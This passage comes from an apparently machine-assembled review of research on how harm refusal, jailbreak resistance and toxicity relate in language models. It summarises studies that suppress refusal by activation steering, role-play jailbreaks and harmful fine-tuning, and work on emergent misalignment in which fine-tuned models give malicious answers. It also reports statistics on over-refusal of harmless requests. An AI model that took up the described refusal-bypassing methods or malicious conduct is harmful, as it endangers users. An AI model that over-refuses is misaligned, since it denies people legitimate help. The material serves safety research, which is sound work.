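Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, studied the final stage, where the model expresses a refusal in words. They computed a direction for a "compliant" persona and added it at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B while the model responded to 313 harmful requests. Refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama, and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

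Zhong and Li then tried to restore refusal by either adding the refusal direction or removing the persona direction. The table shows the percentage of Llama's replies in each class.

| Intervention | Refusal | Harmful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6 | 42.2 | 56.2 |
| Same, refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6 | 95.8 | 1.6 |
| Same, refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8 | 30.7 | 26.5 |
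| Same, persona removed at layer 20 | 96.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Same, persona removed at layer 22 | 85.9 | 10.2 | 3.8 |
| Same, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6 | 44.4 | 54.0 |

They conclude that the model still computes a refusal under persona steering, and that the persona blocks it in the late layers.

The return to 96.8% follows mostly from arithmetic. Zhong and Li added and removed the persona direction at the same layer, so the removal cancelled the steering before any later layer could respond to it, just as ablation turns both (3, 4) and (5, 4) into (0, 4) in the earlier example. The 85.9% at layer 22 is better evidence, because two more layers had processed the steered activations by then and removing a random direction there had no effect.

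Adding the refusal direction at layer 14 did not restore refusal, but this is weak evidence for a late block. In that test, 95.8% of replies counted as harmful, but their average score for leaked harmful information was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3. Adding the direction that early may simply have damaged the output.

The 56.2% in the second row is the share of replies that contained no stock refusal phrase and that neither automated judge flagged as harmful. Zhong and Li describe such replies as typically incoherent or off-topic. So although refusals fell to 1.6%, the model did not help with all of the other 98.4% of requests. The steering had not damaged the model in general, since its answers to 50 harmless questions all stayed coherent.

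It is also unclear whether the persona direction is distinct from refusal. Zhong and Li computed it by contrasting instructions to give full, direct answers with instructions to be evasive, several of which told the model outright to refuse or withhold. The direction therefore partly captures the difference between answering and refusing. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only −0.18 in Llama, but Wollschläger and colleagues had already found several independent refusal directions, and the persona direction could be another one.

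The experiment also doesn't show whether refusal is linked to toxicity. Zhong and Li computed directions for evil, callous, hostile and arrogant personas, and steering with them made replies more hostile. But they tested only the compliant persona's effect on refusal, so it's unclear from this experiment whether a hostile persona blocks refusal in the same way, as OpenAI's toxic persona feature might suggest.

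### What role-play does to the signal

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, ran a more controlled test of the link. They took 920 harmful requests from two standard test sets and wrote a harmless counterpart for each, with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. They placed both versions in four role-play settings and gave them to four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Without role-play, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and test set. With role-play, the average refusal rate across the four settings was between 0% and 10.4%.

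To see what happened inside the models, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the harmless counterparts from the average for the harmful requests. Call this difference r without role-play and δ with it. They measured how much of the original difference survived as

ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

where ⟨δ, r⟩ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖r‖² is the same sum for r with itself. A value of 1 means that the difference is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means that none of it remains there. If r = (2, 0) and δ = (0.2, 0.5), for example, ρ is 0.4/4, or 0.1.

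They calculated ρ over the tokens of the request and again over the template tokens just before the answer. The figures below come from late layers and one of the test sets, for the three models that still refused often enough under role-play to allow a comparison.

| Outcome under role-play | ρ at the request | ρ just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model stopped refusing | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
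| Model still refused | Not compared here | 0.26–0.30 |

When a role-play jailbreak works, most of the model's signal separating harmful from harmless requests is still present at the request, and little of it remains where the answer begins. This is the clearest evidence that a later stage can fail after the model has detected harm. But the signal also shrank by about 70% in cases where the model still refused, so weakening it isn't enough on its own to make the model comply.

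The researchers point out that the comparison is flawed because, in all the models except Gemma 2 9B, the plain requests came with a system prompt and the role-play requests did not. Gemma had no system prompt in either condition and showed the same pattern, with ρ at 0.80 and 0.11, so the missing system prompt probably doesn't explain the result. Where the signal is measured may matter more. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) reports that the refusal signal peaks before the end of the prompt, for example at a question mark, and is weaker at the last token. Measuring it only immediately before the answer could therefore miss part of it.

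Chowdhury and colleagues also intervened on the activations. Adding back the missing difference just before the answer restored refusal, for 100% of the requests in the best settings. They had chosen those settings using the same requests, but related edits also worked on new ones. One edit that reversed the effect of the fictional scenario cut harmful answers by 54.5 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and 71.7 in Gemma. It also raised refusals of the harmless counterparts by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The edit mostly increased refusal in general, without making it depend more closely on harm.

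The team looked in Llama for the connection between the stages. When they replaced the outputs of three attention heads with those from a prompt without the scenario, harmful answers fell by 56.2 points. If these heads were part of a chain of stages, holding a later part fixed should have weakened this effect, but none of the later parts they tested weakened it more than the controls did. They therefore describe the "relay" as a pattern and do not claim to have found the pathway.

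### A drop at the end of the reasoning

Models that write out a chain of thought have more steps at which a signal can be lost. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal and ran it over every token of the chain of thought. In reasoning models with poor safety scores, the predicted chance of refusal rose to about the level seen in safer models and stayed there while the model reasoned. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer.

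The researchers traced the drop to a small number of attention heads. Switching off the 3% of heads that most suppressed refusal brought attack success below 10%. Their more practical remedy was to fine-tune the models on the 700 examples with the largest drops. In a Llama 8B model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, this lowered the rate of harmful answers from 32.0% to 5.0% on plain requests and from 19.0% to 6.0% on disguised ones. Training on all 40,000 available examples lowered the rates slightly further, to 2.5% and 2.0%. The main comparison tested reasoning ability but not over-refusal, so it can't show whether the repair also made the models refuse more harmless requests.

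Yin and colleagues trained their probe on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so a high score could reflect a harmful topic as much as an intention to refuse. If it reflects the topic, the model would represent harm throughout its reasoning without ever forming a refusal, and the process would fail at an earlier stage than the researchers suppose. *First Token Matters* (2026) also finds that, at the start of the chain of thought, the deep layers of reasoning models suppress typical refusal words such as "Sorry" whether or not the model eventually refuses. Suppression at a single moment can therefore be part of how such a model starts to reason and need not be a safety failure.

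### Training the connection

The HARC team turned its account into a training method. Let p be the cosine similarity between the model's activation at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, and q the similarity between its activation at the end of the template and the refusal direction. For a harmful prompt, training minimises

max(0, 0.5 − p) + max(0, 0.5 − q)

and for a harmless one, max(0, p) + max(0, q). A harmful prompt with p = 0.6 and q = 0.1 costs 0.4, all of it from the weak refusal signal. Similar penalties apply to the first 32 tokens of the answer. Two further terms teach the model to write refusals and keep its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

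The average attack success score across four types of attack fell from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen 2.5 7B, which are 4.67-fold and 4.75-fold cuts. These scores are a judge's average harmfulness rating, rescaled to 0 to 1, not the share of attempts that succeeded. The team also trained versions without some of the terms, which shows how much the coupling penalties contributed. The next table covers three of the four attacks and reports over-refusal on the safe XSTest prompts.

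| Training | Llama: attack score | Llama: over-refusal | Qwen: attack score | Qwen: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 10.9% | 0.631 | 9.1% |
| Refusal examples only | 0.180 | 23.9% | 0.312 | 33.9% |
| Refusal examples and harmless-prompt term | 0.233 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 9.6% |
| Full method | 0.120 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 2.6% |

About 70% of the improvement in Llama and half of it in Qwen came without any coupling. The penalties then roughly halved the remaining attack score and also lowered over-refusal, which is a better result than making a model refuse more.

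It is less certain that a stronger link caused this. Each penalty acts on its own direction, so the method could work by improving detection and refusal separately. The researchers acknowledge that it links the two only indirectly. The directions did become more closely aligned in the trained layers. A more direct test would add the same amount of the harmfulness direction before and after training and check whether it causes more refusals of harmful requests after training.

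The attack that disguises requests as code weakened only slightly. Its score fell from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen. The linked-stages view can explain this, because those prompts contained little harm signal to connect to anything. In Llama 3.1 70B, however, the same attack's score fell from 0.688 to 0.242.

Over-refusal also increased more in the larger models. On XSTest, it rose from 4.8% to 6.5% in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.4% to 3.5% in Qwen 2.5 72B. On CoCoNot, another test that includes harmless requests, it rose from 2.0% to 7.4% and from 2.7% to 14.8%, respectively. None of the attacks were adapted to the new training, so the method may hold up less well against someone who knows how it works.

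### What the view predicts

A small invented model shows why the strength of a link should matter differently from a general readiness to refuse. Suppose that a model refuses when

w·h + b − a > 0.5

where h is the harm signal, w the strength of its link to refusal, b the general readiness to refuse, and a the pressure from an attack. A plain harmful request has h = 1 and a = 0. The same request under attack has a = 0.6, and a harmless request with alarming words has h = 0.4 and a = 0.

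| Settings | Plain harmful | Harmful, under attack | Harmless, alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1, b = 0 | 1.0, refuses | 0.4, answers | 0.4, answers |
| w = 1, b = 0.2 | 1.2, refuses | 0.6, refuses | 0.6, refuses |
| w = 1.2, b = 0 | 1.2, refuses | 0.6, refuses | 0.48, answers |

Raising either number stops the attack, but only raising b causes a new over-refusal. The edits that Chowdhury and colleagues made to Llama and Gemma look like an increase in b, while the HARC results in the smaller models look more like an increase in w. Raising w has this advantage only up to a point, because at w = 1.3 the model refuses the harmless request too. How far a developer can strengthen the link without more over-refusal therefore depends on how well the model already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

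If the stages can fail separately, different kinds of training should help against different attacks. Training that improves detection should help most against attacks that hide the harm, such as requests written in code. Training that strengthens the link between detection and refusal should help most against role-play, where the model still detects the harm. Further training on undisguised harmful requests should do little for a model that already refuses nearly all of them, except make it refuse more harmless ones. None of this training should change how often the model uses abusive language in answers to ordinary questions. It would count against this view if every method that raised jailbreak resistance also raised over-refusal, even in models that distinguish harmful from harmless requests well.

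## Does training for one target change the others?

If a single disposition produces all three targets, training that improves one should improve the other two. If the targets are separate, training for one should leave the others roughly unchanged. If they are linked stages, training a model to refuse plainly worded harmful requests should help against a jailbreak only where the model still detects the harm and connects it to refusal, and it should not affect abusive language in ordinary answers.

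Researchers can test these predictions by training a model on one target and measuring another, but only if the training examples differ in that target alone. Much of the data developers use rewards courtesy and refusals together, so narrower training tends to be more informative, including training that makes a model worse.

### Preference training that left toxicity alone

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) ran an early test. They trained Llama 7B and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, none of which were already assistants, on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They first used supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies, then trained one copy of each model with DPO and another with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF.

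They measured expected maximum toxicity on about 1,200 prompts that easily elicit toxic text and another 1,200 non-toxic prompts, using five continuations per prompt instead of the original 25. They ran each set with two system prompts, one telling the model to follow human morals and the other telling it to prefer rude and toxic language. In all four settings, toxicity tended to rise slightly after supervised fine-tuning and fall again after DPO or PPO. The net change was negligible and often within the error bars.

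The training also raised the models' rate of agreement with stereotyped statements from under 40% to over 80%. The average rate at which they failed to recognise immoral actions as wrong fell from 56.8% to 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. The format of the questions may explain both changes. A model does worse on the bias test when it answers "Yes", because that means agreeing with a stereotyped statement. On the ethics test, "Yes" means the action is wrong, which is always the correct answer because all 983 actions in the test are wrong. A model that had become readier to say "Yes" would therefore do worse on bias and better on ethics. Li and colleagues do suggest that the helpfulness data made the models more agreeable, but they use this to explain only the bias result and treat the ethics result as a real improvement.

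Toxicity probably stayed about the same because of the training data. The preferred replies had an average toxicity score of 0.13, compared with 0.18 for the rejected ones, and 5.7% of the preferred replies scored above 0.5. Supervised fine-tuning therefore taught the models to imitate some toxic replies, and the comparisons that followed gave only a weak signal against toxicity. In the experiments that Lee, Yang and their colleagues ran on GPT-2 and larger models, the pairs were designed to differ in toxicity, and DPO reduced toxicity sharply.

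The result counts against the assumption that training on data labelled "harmless" will improve everything the label covers. It is weaker evidence that toxicity and refusal are separable, because the team did not measure refusal, and the models may not have become more likely to refuse. The models were also small and are now several generations old.

### When a model loses its refusals

A later study instead looked at toxicity in models whose refusals had weakened. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two assistants, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, using two datasets of everyday questions and answers. Each dataset had 14,624 examples, and neither included questions about safety. They then gave the models 440 unsafe instructions.

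Harmful compliance rose substantially for every combination of model and dataset. After four passes through one dataset, Llama's compliance rate ranged from 73% to 82%, depending only on the random seed. Llama lost much less of its refusal behaviour when trained on its own answers to the same questions, so the unfamiliar content or format of the dataset answers seems to cause most of the loss.

For the requests that asked for hate speech, the team also scored the toxicity of the answers with Perspective API, excluding refusals. In Mistral, both the mean and the maximum toxicity clearly rose with fine-tuning, though the mean reached only about 0.3. In Llama, the mean changed much less, even though the model followed more of the unsafe instructions. One of the Llama answers that counted as compliance was essentially harmless.

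The Llama result fits the view that refusal and toxicity are separate. The Mistral result looks like a link between them, but the scoring method could have produced it. Fraser and colleagues scored only the answers, not the refusals, so the average covered a different set of requests as refusals disappeared. A model that at first answers only the mildest requests for hate speech, and later answers the nastier ones too, will show rising toxicity even if it would always have worded each answer the same way. Scoring replies to harmless questions would avoid this problem.

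### Insecure code and trained compliance

Research on emergent misalignment comes closest to a double dissociation. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan et al., 2025) first described the effect in GPT-4o fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user. The follow-up in Nature, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026), explains how the effect differs from a loss of refusal.

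The training data consisted of 6,000 coding tasks, each with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight selected questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o gave none. After the same training, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models.

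The team compared these models with others that they had fine-tuned to accept harmful requests.

| Fine-tuned on | Explicit harmful requests | Harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Typically still refuses | Broadly misaligned answers |
| Accepting harmful requests | Complies | No comparable misalignment |

Each kind of training changed one behaviour and left the other mostly unchanged. That pattern is hard to explain if a single quantity controls both refusal and good conduct on harmless questions. However, the article describes the refusal results in words rather than numbers, and "typically" allows for some loss of refusal.

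*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in another model. Fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 14B on risky financial advice sharply raised its rate of misaligned answers to harmless questions, but had no strong effect on its results on StrongREJECT, a test of harmful compliance by Souly and colleagues. The paper concludes that emergent misalignment leaves answers to harmful questions largely unaffected.

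They also found that the misalignment was easy to reverse. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed enough to repair the model, and the repair held even after a second round of bad advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the team matched their lengths, the bad advice made the model misaligned again. The size of such effects can therefore depend on features of the data unrelated to safety.

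Betley's team suspects that models generalize from the assistant's apparent intent in the training examples. When the user in those examples asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching, training on the same code did not cause similar misalignment. This would explain why training a model to slip flaws into an unsuspecting user's program has different effects from training it to provide harmful material on request. The first would teach the model something like malice, while the second would teach it obedience.

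It also makes it less surprising that refusal survives. The insecure-code examples contain ordinary requests, so the model gets no practice in accepting harmful ones. Harmful fine-tuning, which usually means training a model to go along with harmful requests, trains against refusal directly. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a study of code generation, it cut the probability that a reply would open with a refusal from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07 across five models. Refusal can also weaken inside a model that still refuses. Vetter and colleagues found that features for refusal become less active after training on bad advice, so a model may keep refusing but be closer to complying.

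Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether safety training protects a model from emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned both ordinary GPT-4o and the internal version that had never learned to refuse on bad advice, and both became misaligned to a similar degree. But when they used reinforcement learning to reward bad advice in o3-mini, a reasoning model, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. The team guesses that the starting point matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from answers it produces itself. Safety training therefore protected the model only under reinforcement learning, which doesn't clearly favour any of the three views.

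### Are misaligned answers toxic answers?

The comparison between insecure code and trained compliance is relevant to toxicity only if misaligned answers also tend to be toxic. The judge in the Nature study, another copy of GPT-4o, rated how harmful an answer was, not specifically whether its language was abusive. An answer can be rated very harmful and still be civil. In one published example, the model gives a bored user dangerous advice about old medicines in a friendly tone. A statement that AI should enslave humans needn't contain an insult either. Other answers praised Nazi ideology, and a toxicity classifier would be more likely to flag those.

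The study therefore separates refusing harmful requests from behaving maliciously when nobody has asked for anything harmful. This is a problem for the idea of a general disposition against harm. It doesn't settle whether refusal and toxicity are separable, although OpenAI's toxic persona feature gives some reason to expect abusive language alongside the malicious behavior. Running a toxicity classifier over the answers of both sets of fine-tuned models would be an easy way to find out.

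### Toxic text in the pretraining data

Lee and colleagues found that DPO leaves a model's capacity for toxic text in place. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded from this, in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, that if later training can't remove the capacity, developers might do better to give the model a clearer concept of toxicity in the first place, so that they can suppress it more precisely.

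The team trained versions of Olmo 1B from scratch on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text, plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content. The share of 4chan posts ranged from 0% to 25% of the total. When the training data included these posts, probes on the model's attention heads classified toxic statements slightly more accurately, and more heads had very accurate probes. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan posts. Each cell gives toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen (statements about demographic groups) and RealToxicityPrompts.

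| Later intervention | Clean pretraining | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 | 49.5 / 46.1 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 29.7 | 27.5 / 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 | 16.3 / 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 13.3 | 2.6 / 7.1 |

The model trained on toxic text started out more toxic than the clean model but was less toxic after every intervention in the table. This advantage shrank when the share of toxic text rose well above 10%. DPO with general preference data barely lowered toxicity in the clean model, and *More RLHF, More Trust?* reports a similar result. How much preference training reduces toxicity may therefore depend partly on what the model learned beforehand.

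The researchers also tested adversarial prompts, using an automated search to find them for 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of requests for the clean model and 82% for the other model. Strong steering away from toxicity lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%.

An intervention aimed at toxic language roughly halved the success of a jailbreak, but this is weaker evidence for a single disposition than it first appears. These versions of Olmo had no assistant training, so they had presumably never learned to refuse and the attack had little to overcome. Strong steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, raising the loss from 2.60 to 2.88 in the clean model and from 2.62 to 3.23 in the other. The steered models may have produced fewer usable harmful answers because they produced fewer usable answers of any kind. Steering along a random direction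 until the loss rose by the same amount would help test this.

Li and colleagues suggest that toxic pretraining can harden a model against attacks. Of 200 attacks, 77 succeeded against the model with toxic pretraining and 92 against the one without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference also appeared only when the models were steered, and the steered model with toxic pretraining had the higher loss. They have much stronger evidence that toxic data makes toxicity easier to reduce, since that effect holds across DPO, prompting and steering.

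### From one kind of harm to another

Refusal training could carry over in two ways, to other kinds of harm and to disguised versions of the same request. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, studied the first by training two models to stop refusing in one area and measuring refusal in others. They call the spread "emergent misalignment", but they measured lost refusals. The areas they trained on were cybersecurity and what they call "safety", which drew on several general sets of harmful requests. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

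| Model and test | Before | After cybersecurity training | After general safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B: cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B: general safety | 94 | 64 | 37 |
| Mistral 7B: bias | 97 | 95 | 40 |
| Mistral 7B: toxic statements | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B: cybersecurity | 93 | 10 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B: general safety | 98 | 91 | 18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B: bias | 100 | 95 | 62 |
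| Qwen 2.5 7B: toxic statements | 100 | 100 | 71 |

Training models to stop refusing cybersecurity requests had a limited effect on refusals in other areas, while training them to stop refusing general harmful requests affected refusals in almost every other area. In Mistral, the general training reduced cybersecurity refusals nearly as much as the cybersecurity training did. The spread also matched how similar Mistral's internal representations of the areas were before any of this training. In an early layer, the direction for cybersecurity prompts was similar mainly to the one for general safety prompts, which overlapped with those for all the other areas.

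The rows for toxic statements show how well the models refused ToxiGen prompts about women, so they measure harm refusal, not the toxicity of the models' own language. Those refusals held up best. If a single control governed all refusals, one would expect these to fall with the rest, unless the model responded more strongly to prejudice than to other kinds of harm. In that case, the control would have to weaken further before the model stopped refusing these prompts.

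When the team added examples of refusals in the other areas to the training, much of the lost refusal returned. In Qwen, the cybersecurity refusal rate rose from 13% to 55%, compared with 93% originally. Developers can therefore change refusal in one area without changing the others as much, but by default the change spreads broadly.

### From plain requests to disguised ones

Safety training carries over to disguised requests much better for some attacks than for others. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports these attack success rates, in percent. The last column shows Llama 2 after a further round of safety training that the paper labels CAT.

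| Type of request | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B with CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Persuasive argument | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Rewriting by another model, often as fiction | 18.5 | 11.0 | 31.0 |
| Automated search | 17.5 | 58.0 | 19.5 |

Llama 2 refuses almost all plain requests and almost all those that come with a persuasive argument, so its refusal extends to one kind of disguised request. It fails against automated search more than half the time. The further training cut that failure rate by two thirds but nearly tripled the success rate of rewritten requests, and the confidence intervals for the rewritten-request rates before and after training don't overlap. Resistance to one attack therefore doesn't reliably predict resistance to another, even within the same model.

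Carry-over to other languages is uneven too, as Wang, Wang and colleagues found in their study of 14 languages.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at why carry-over fails. It measures "safety" on plain requests and "robustness" under attack separately, using StrongREJECT scores from 0 to 1, where higher means more harmful. The methods it tests include aligners, which are separate models that read a draft answer and rewrite it if necessary. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B without assistant training.

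| Aligner | Plain request | Encoding A | Encoding B | Request forbids refusing | Request dictates a style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.305 | 0.171 | 0.102 | 0.119 | 0.121 |
| Granite-aligner | 0.113 | 0.171 | 0.102 | 0.090 | 0.183 |
| W2S-aligner | 0.055 | 0.129 | 0.050 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| Ethical-aligner | 0.098 | 0.061 | 0.012 | 0.035 | 0.043 |

Each column has to be interpreted separately. Attacks lower the scores in the first row because this model rarely refuses even without an attack and probably handles encoded text badly, so its answers become less useful.

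Granite-aligner cut harm on plain requests by almost two thirds but had no effect on encoded ones. The same happened with Mistral 7B, whose score on plain requests fell from 0.390 to 0.142 while both encoded scores stayed exactly the same. This aligner first classifies an answer as harmful or not, then rewrites only the answers it flags. The unchanged scores suggest that it flagged nothing in the encoded exchanges, which would be expected under the linked-stages view if detection failed.

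Ethical-aligner did well in every column because it rewrites almost every answer, so it doesn't need to recognize disguised harm. In a separate test on XSTest answers, it altered nearly all the harmless ones as well as nearly all the harmful ones. Azmat and colleagues tested correctors that work on another model's output, which makes the failure easy to locate. A chat model that does its own refusing may instead fail at a later stage, as the role-play experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues suggest.

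Training a model to refuse plain harmful requests does not fully carry over to disguised ones, and some developers train directly to close that gap. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a failure of invariance, meaning that a change of wording changes the response even though the intent is the same. The remedy is to train the model to answer a disguised request as it would answer the plain one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses a training set of cases in which a model refused the plain request but answered a disguised version. There were between 830 and 1,330 such cases per model, depending on how prone the model was to refuse.

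Broader refusal training helps somewhat. But in the HARC experiments, training on refusal examples alone also made the models refuse harmless requests more often. The linked-stages view predicts this when training doesn't specifically strengthen the link between refusal and harm.

### Which predictions held

Three targets allow six directions of transfer, and the evidence is concentrated in two of them.

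| Training changes | Effect measured on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harm refusal | Jailbreak resistance | Partial carry-over that depends on the attack |
| Harm refusal | Toxicity | Little change in Llama, a rise in Mistral that selection may explain |
| Toxicity | Jailbreak resistance | Fewer successful attacks, in a model without assistant training |
| Jailbreak resistance | Harm refusal | Almost no room for improvement |
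| Toxicity | Harm refusal | No direct test among these studies |
| Jailbreak resistance | Toxicity | No direct test among these studies |

For refusal and jailbreak resistance, the linked-stages view fits the results best. Training for one should have affected the other more evenly if both came from a single disposition, and not at all if they were fully separate. For refusal and toxicity, the results fit the view that the two are separate better than they fit the other views, but the evidence is thin. The clearest comparison, between models trained on insecure code and models trained to comply, measured malice rather than toxic language.

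Assistants that already refuse almost all harmful requests are poor subjects for some of these tests. In the fourth row, Llama 2 went from 1.0% to 0.0% on plain requests after CAT, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Jailbreak training would have more room to increase refusals in a model that starts with a moderate refusal rate.

Researchers could easily test whether training against toxicity changes refusal. They could train such a model on pairs of rude and civil answers to harmless questions, and count how many polite requests for malware it refuses before and after. They could use the same model to test whether training against jailbreaks changes the tone of its ordinary answers. Agent tasks need separate tests, because nearly all the results here come from single replies, and an assistant that uses software tools over many steps may receive a harmful task only in harmless-looking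 pieces.

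## Can improving one target make another worse?

Training a model for one target can leave another unchanged or make it worse. In some cases the two targets may conflict, so that any method that improves one will worsen the other. In others the method may be crude, and a better one would bring the same improvement without the loss. Many of the losses that researchers report are in something other than toxicity, harm refusal or jailbreak resistance. A model that refuses too much, for example, is less useful but can still score well on all three.

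### Better instruction-following, more toxic language

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early assistant model, using supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF. The team tested the models on 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with a larger share of toxic prompts than usual, and scored the continuations with Perspective API. In some runs they told the model to be polite and respectful, and in others to be as biased and offensive as possible. The table gives the average toxicity for the largest models.

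| Instruction | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful and much more toxic when asked to be offensive. Switching between these instructions changed GPT-3's toxicity score by 0.05 and InstructGPT's by 0.20. With no instruction, the two models were about equally toxic. The training therefore gave users more control over toxicity without lowering it by default.

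The size of the effect varied a lot between models. Under the offensive instruction, toxicity rose from 0.250 to 0.263 in the smallest pair of models and from 0.261 to 0.512 in the middle pair. The model with only supervised fine-tuning was less toxic than GPT-3 in every comparison, but raters found its continuations followed least well from the prompts. The team suspects that many were very short or degenerate.

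OpenAI had not trained InstructGPT to refuse, so this result is not a conflict between two safety targets. The team deliberately allowed the model to produce harmful text when a user asked for it. An instruction to be offensive is a plainly worded request for toxic text, so the result is a failure of harm refusal. In one published example, a user asks how to shoplift without getting caught. GPT-3 responds with a list of similar questions, while InstructGPT gives general tips. GPT-3 was safer here only because it hadn't learned to treat the text as a request.

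*DecodingTrust* (2023) found a similar pattern in models that OpenAI had trained to avoid offensive content. The researchers compared the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 under an ordinary system prompt and an adversarial one that encouraged toxic language. They measured expected maximum toxicity over 25 continuations.

| System prompt | Text to continue | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
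| Ordinary | Toxic | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary | Non-toxic | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Adversarial | Toxic | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Adversarial | Non-toxic | 0.76 | 0.91 |

GPT-4 was about as toxic as GPT-3.5 by default, but more toxic when given adversarial prompts. The researchers suggest this is because GPT-4 follows instructions more accurately, including harmful ones. Their stereotype test is consistent with that explanation. When the system prompt changed from permitting offensive statements to encouraging bias against a particular group, GPT-3.5's rate of agreement with stereotypes rose by 0.35 and GPT-4's rose by 0.54.

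The explanation is plausible, but the two models also differ in size, data and training, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. Resistance to one kind of jailbreak got worse while a general ability improved. This is hard to call a trade-off between targets, since GPT-4's default toxicity was hardly better than GPT-3.5's.

Both comparisons are dated, and we can learn little about current assistants from their numbers. But a model that follows instructions better can still do more harm whenever its refusals fail.

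### A protective prompt that backfired

Developers can also try to make a model safer by changing its system prompt. Luong, Le and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models*. They selected 2,546 prompts from real conversations with chatbots, choosing ones that drew very toxic replies, including some jailbreaks. They then added a protective system prompt that Meta had written for its Llama 2 chat models.

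With this prompt, the toxicity of OpenChat 3.5's replies fell from 0.54 to 0.27, but the toxicity of Orca 2 13B's replies to one jailbreak template rose from 0.55 to 0.62.

The rise is weak evidence of a conflict between reducing default toxicity and resisting jailbreaks. The two results come from different models, so they don't show that any one model became less toxic by default and more toxic under attack. Luong and colleagues report no significance test, and some of their templates may cover little more than 20 prompts, so a rise of 0.07 could be due to chance. The size of OpenChat's improvement is also a little uncertain, because the main results list its toxicity without the protective prompt as 0.585.

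In the same study, the effect of a template depended heavily on the model. GPT-3.5 had a toxicity score of 0.58 on one template and 0.03 on another, while Orca 2 7B scored 0.26 and 0.45 on the same two. With this much variation, a defence that helps on average will probably fail for some combination of model and attack. If the rise in Orca is real, the most likely explanation is that the method was crude, since Meta had written the prompt for other models.

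### When jailbreak training weakens refusal

Work on jailbreak defences gives better evidence that improving one target can make another worse. In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) tested several ways of training Llama 3.1 8B to resist particular attacks, including their own method, ASGuard. The table covers two of the attacks, one that automatically searches for adversarial text and one that rewrites the request as formal logic. One defence is ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of refusals and everyday chat. Another, representation bending, trains the model's activations away from unsafe states. All numbers are percentages.

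| Attack | Defence | Attack success | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search | None | 15 | 88.5 | 28.9 |
| Automated search | Fine-tuning | 2 | 66.1 | 2.3 |
| Automated search | Representation bending | 5 | 94.3 | 50.4 |
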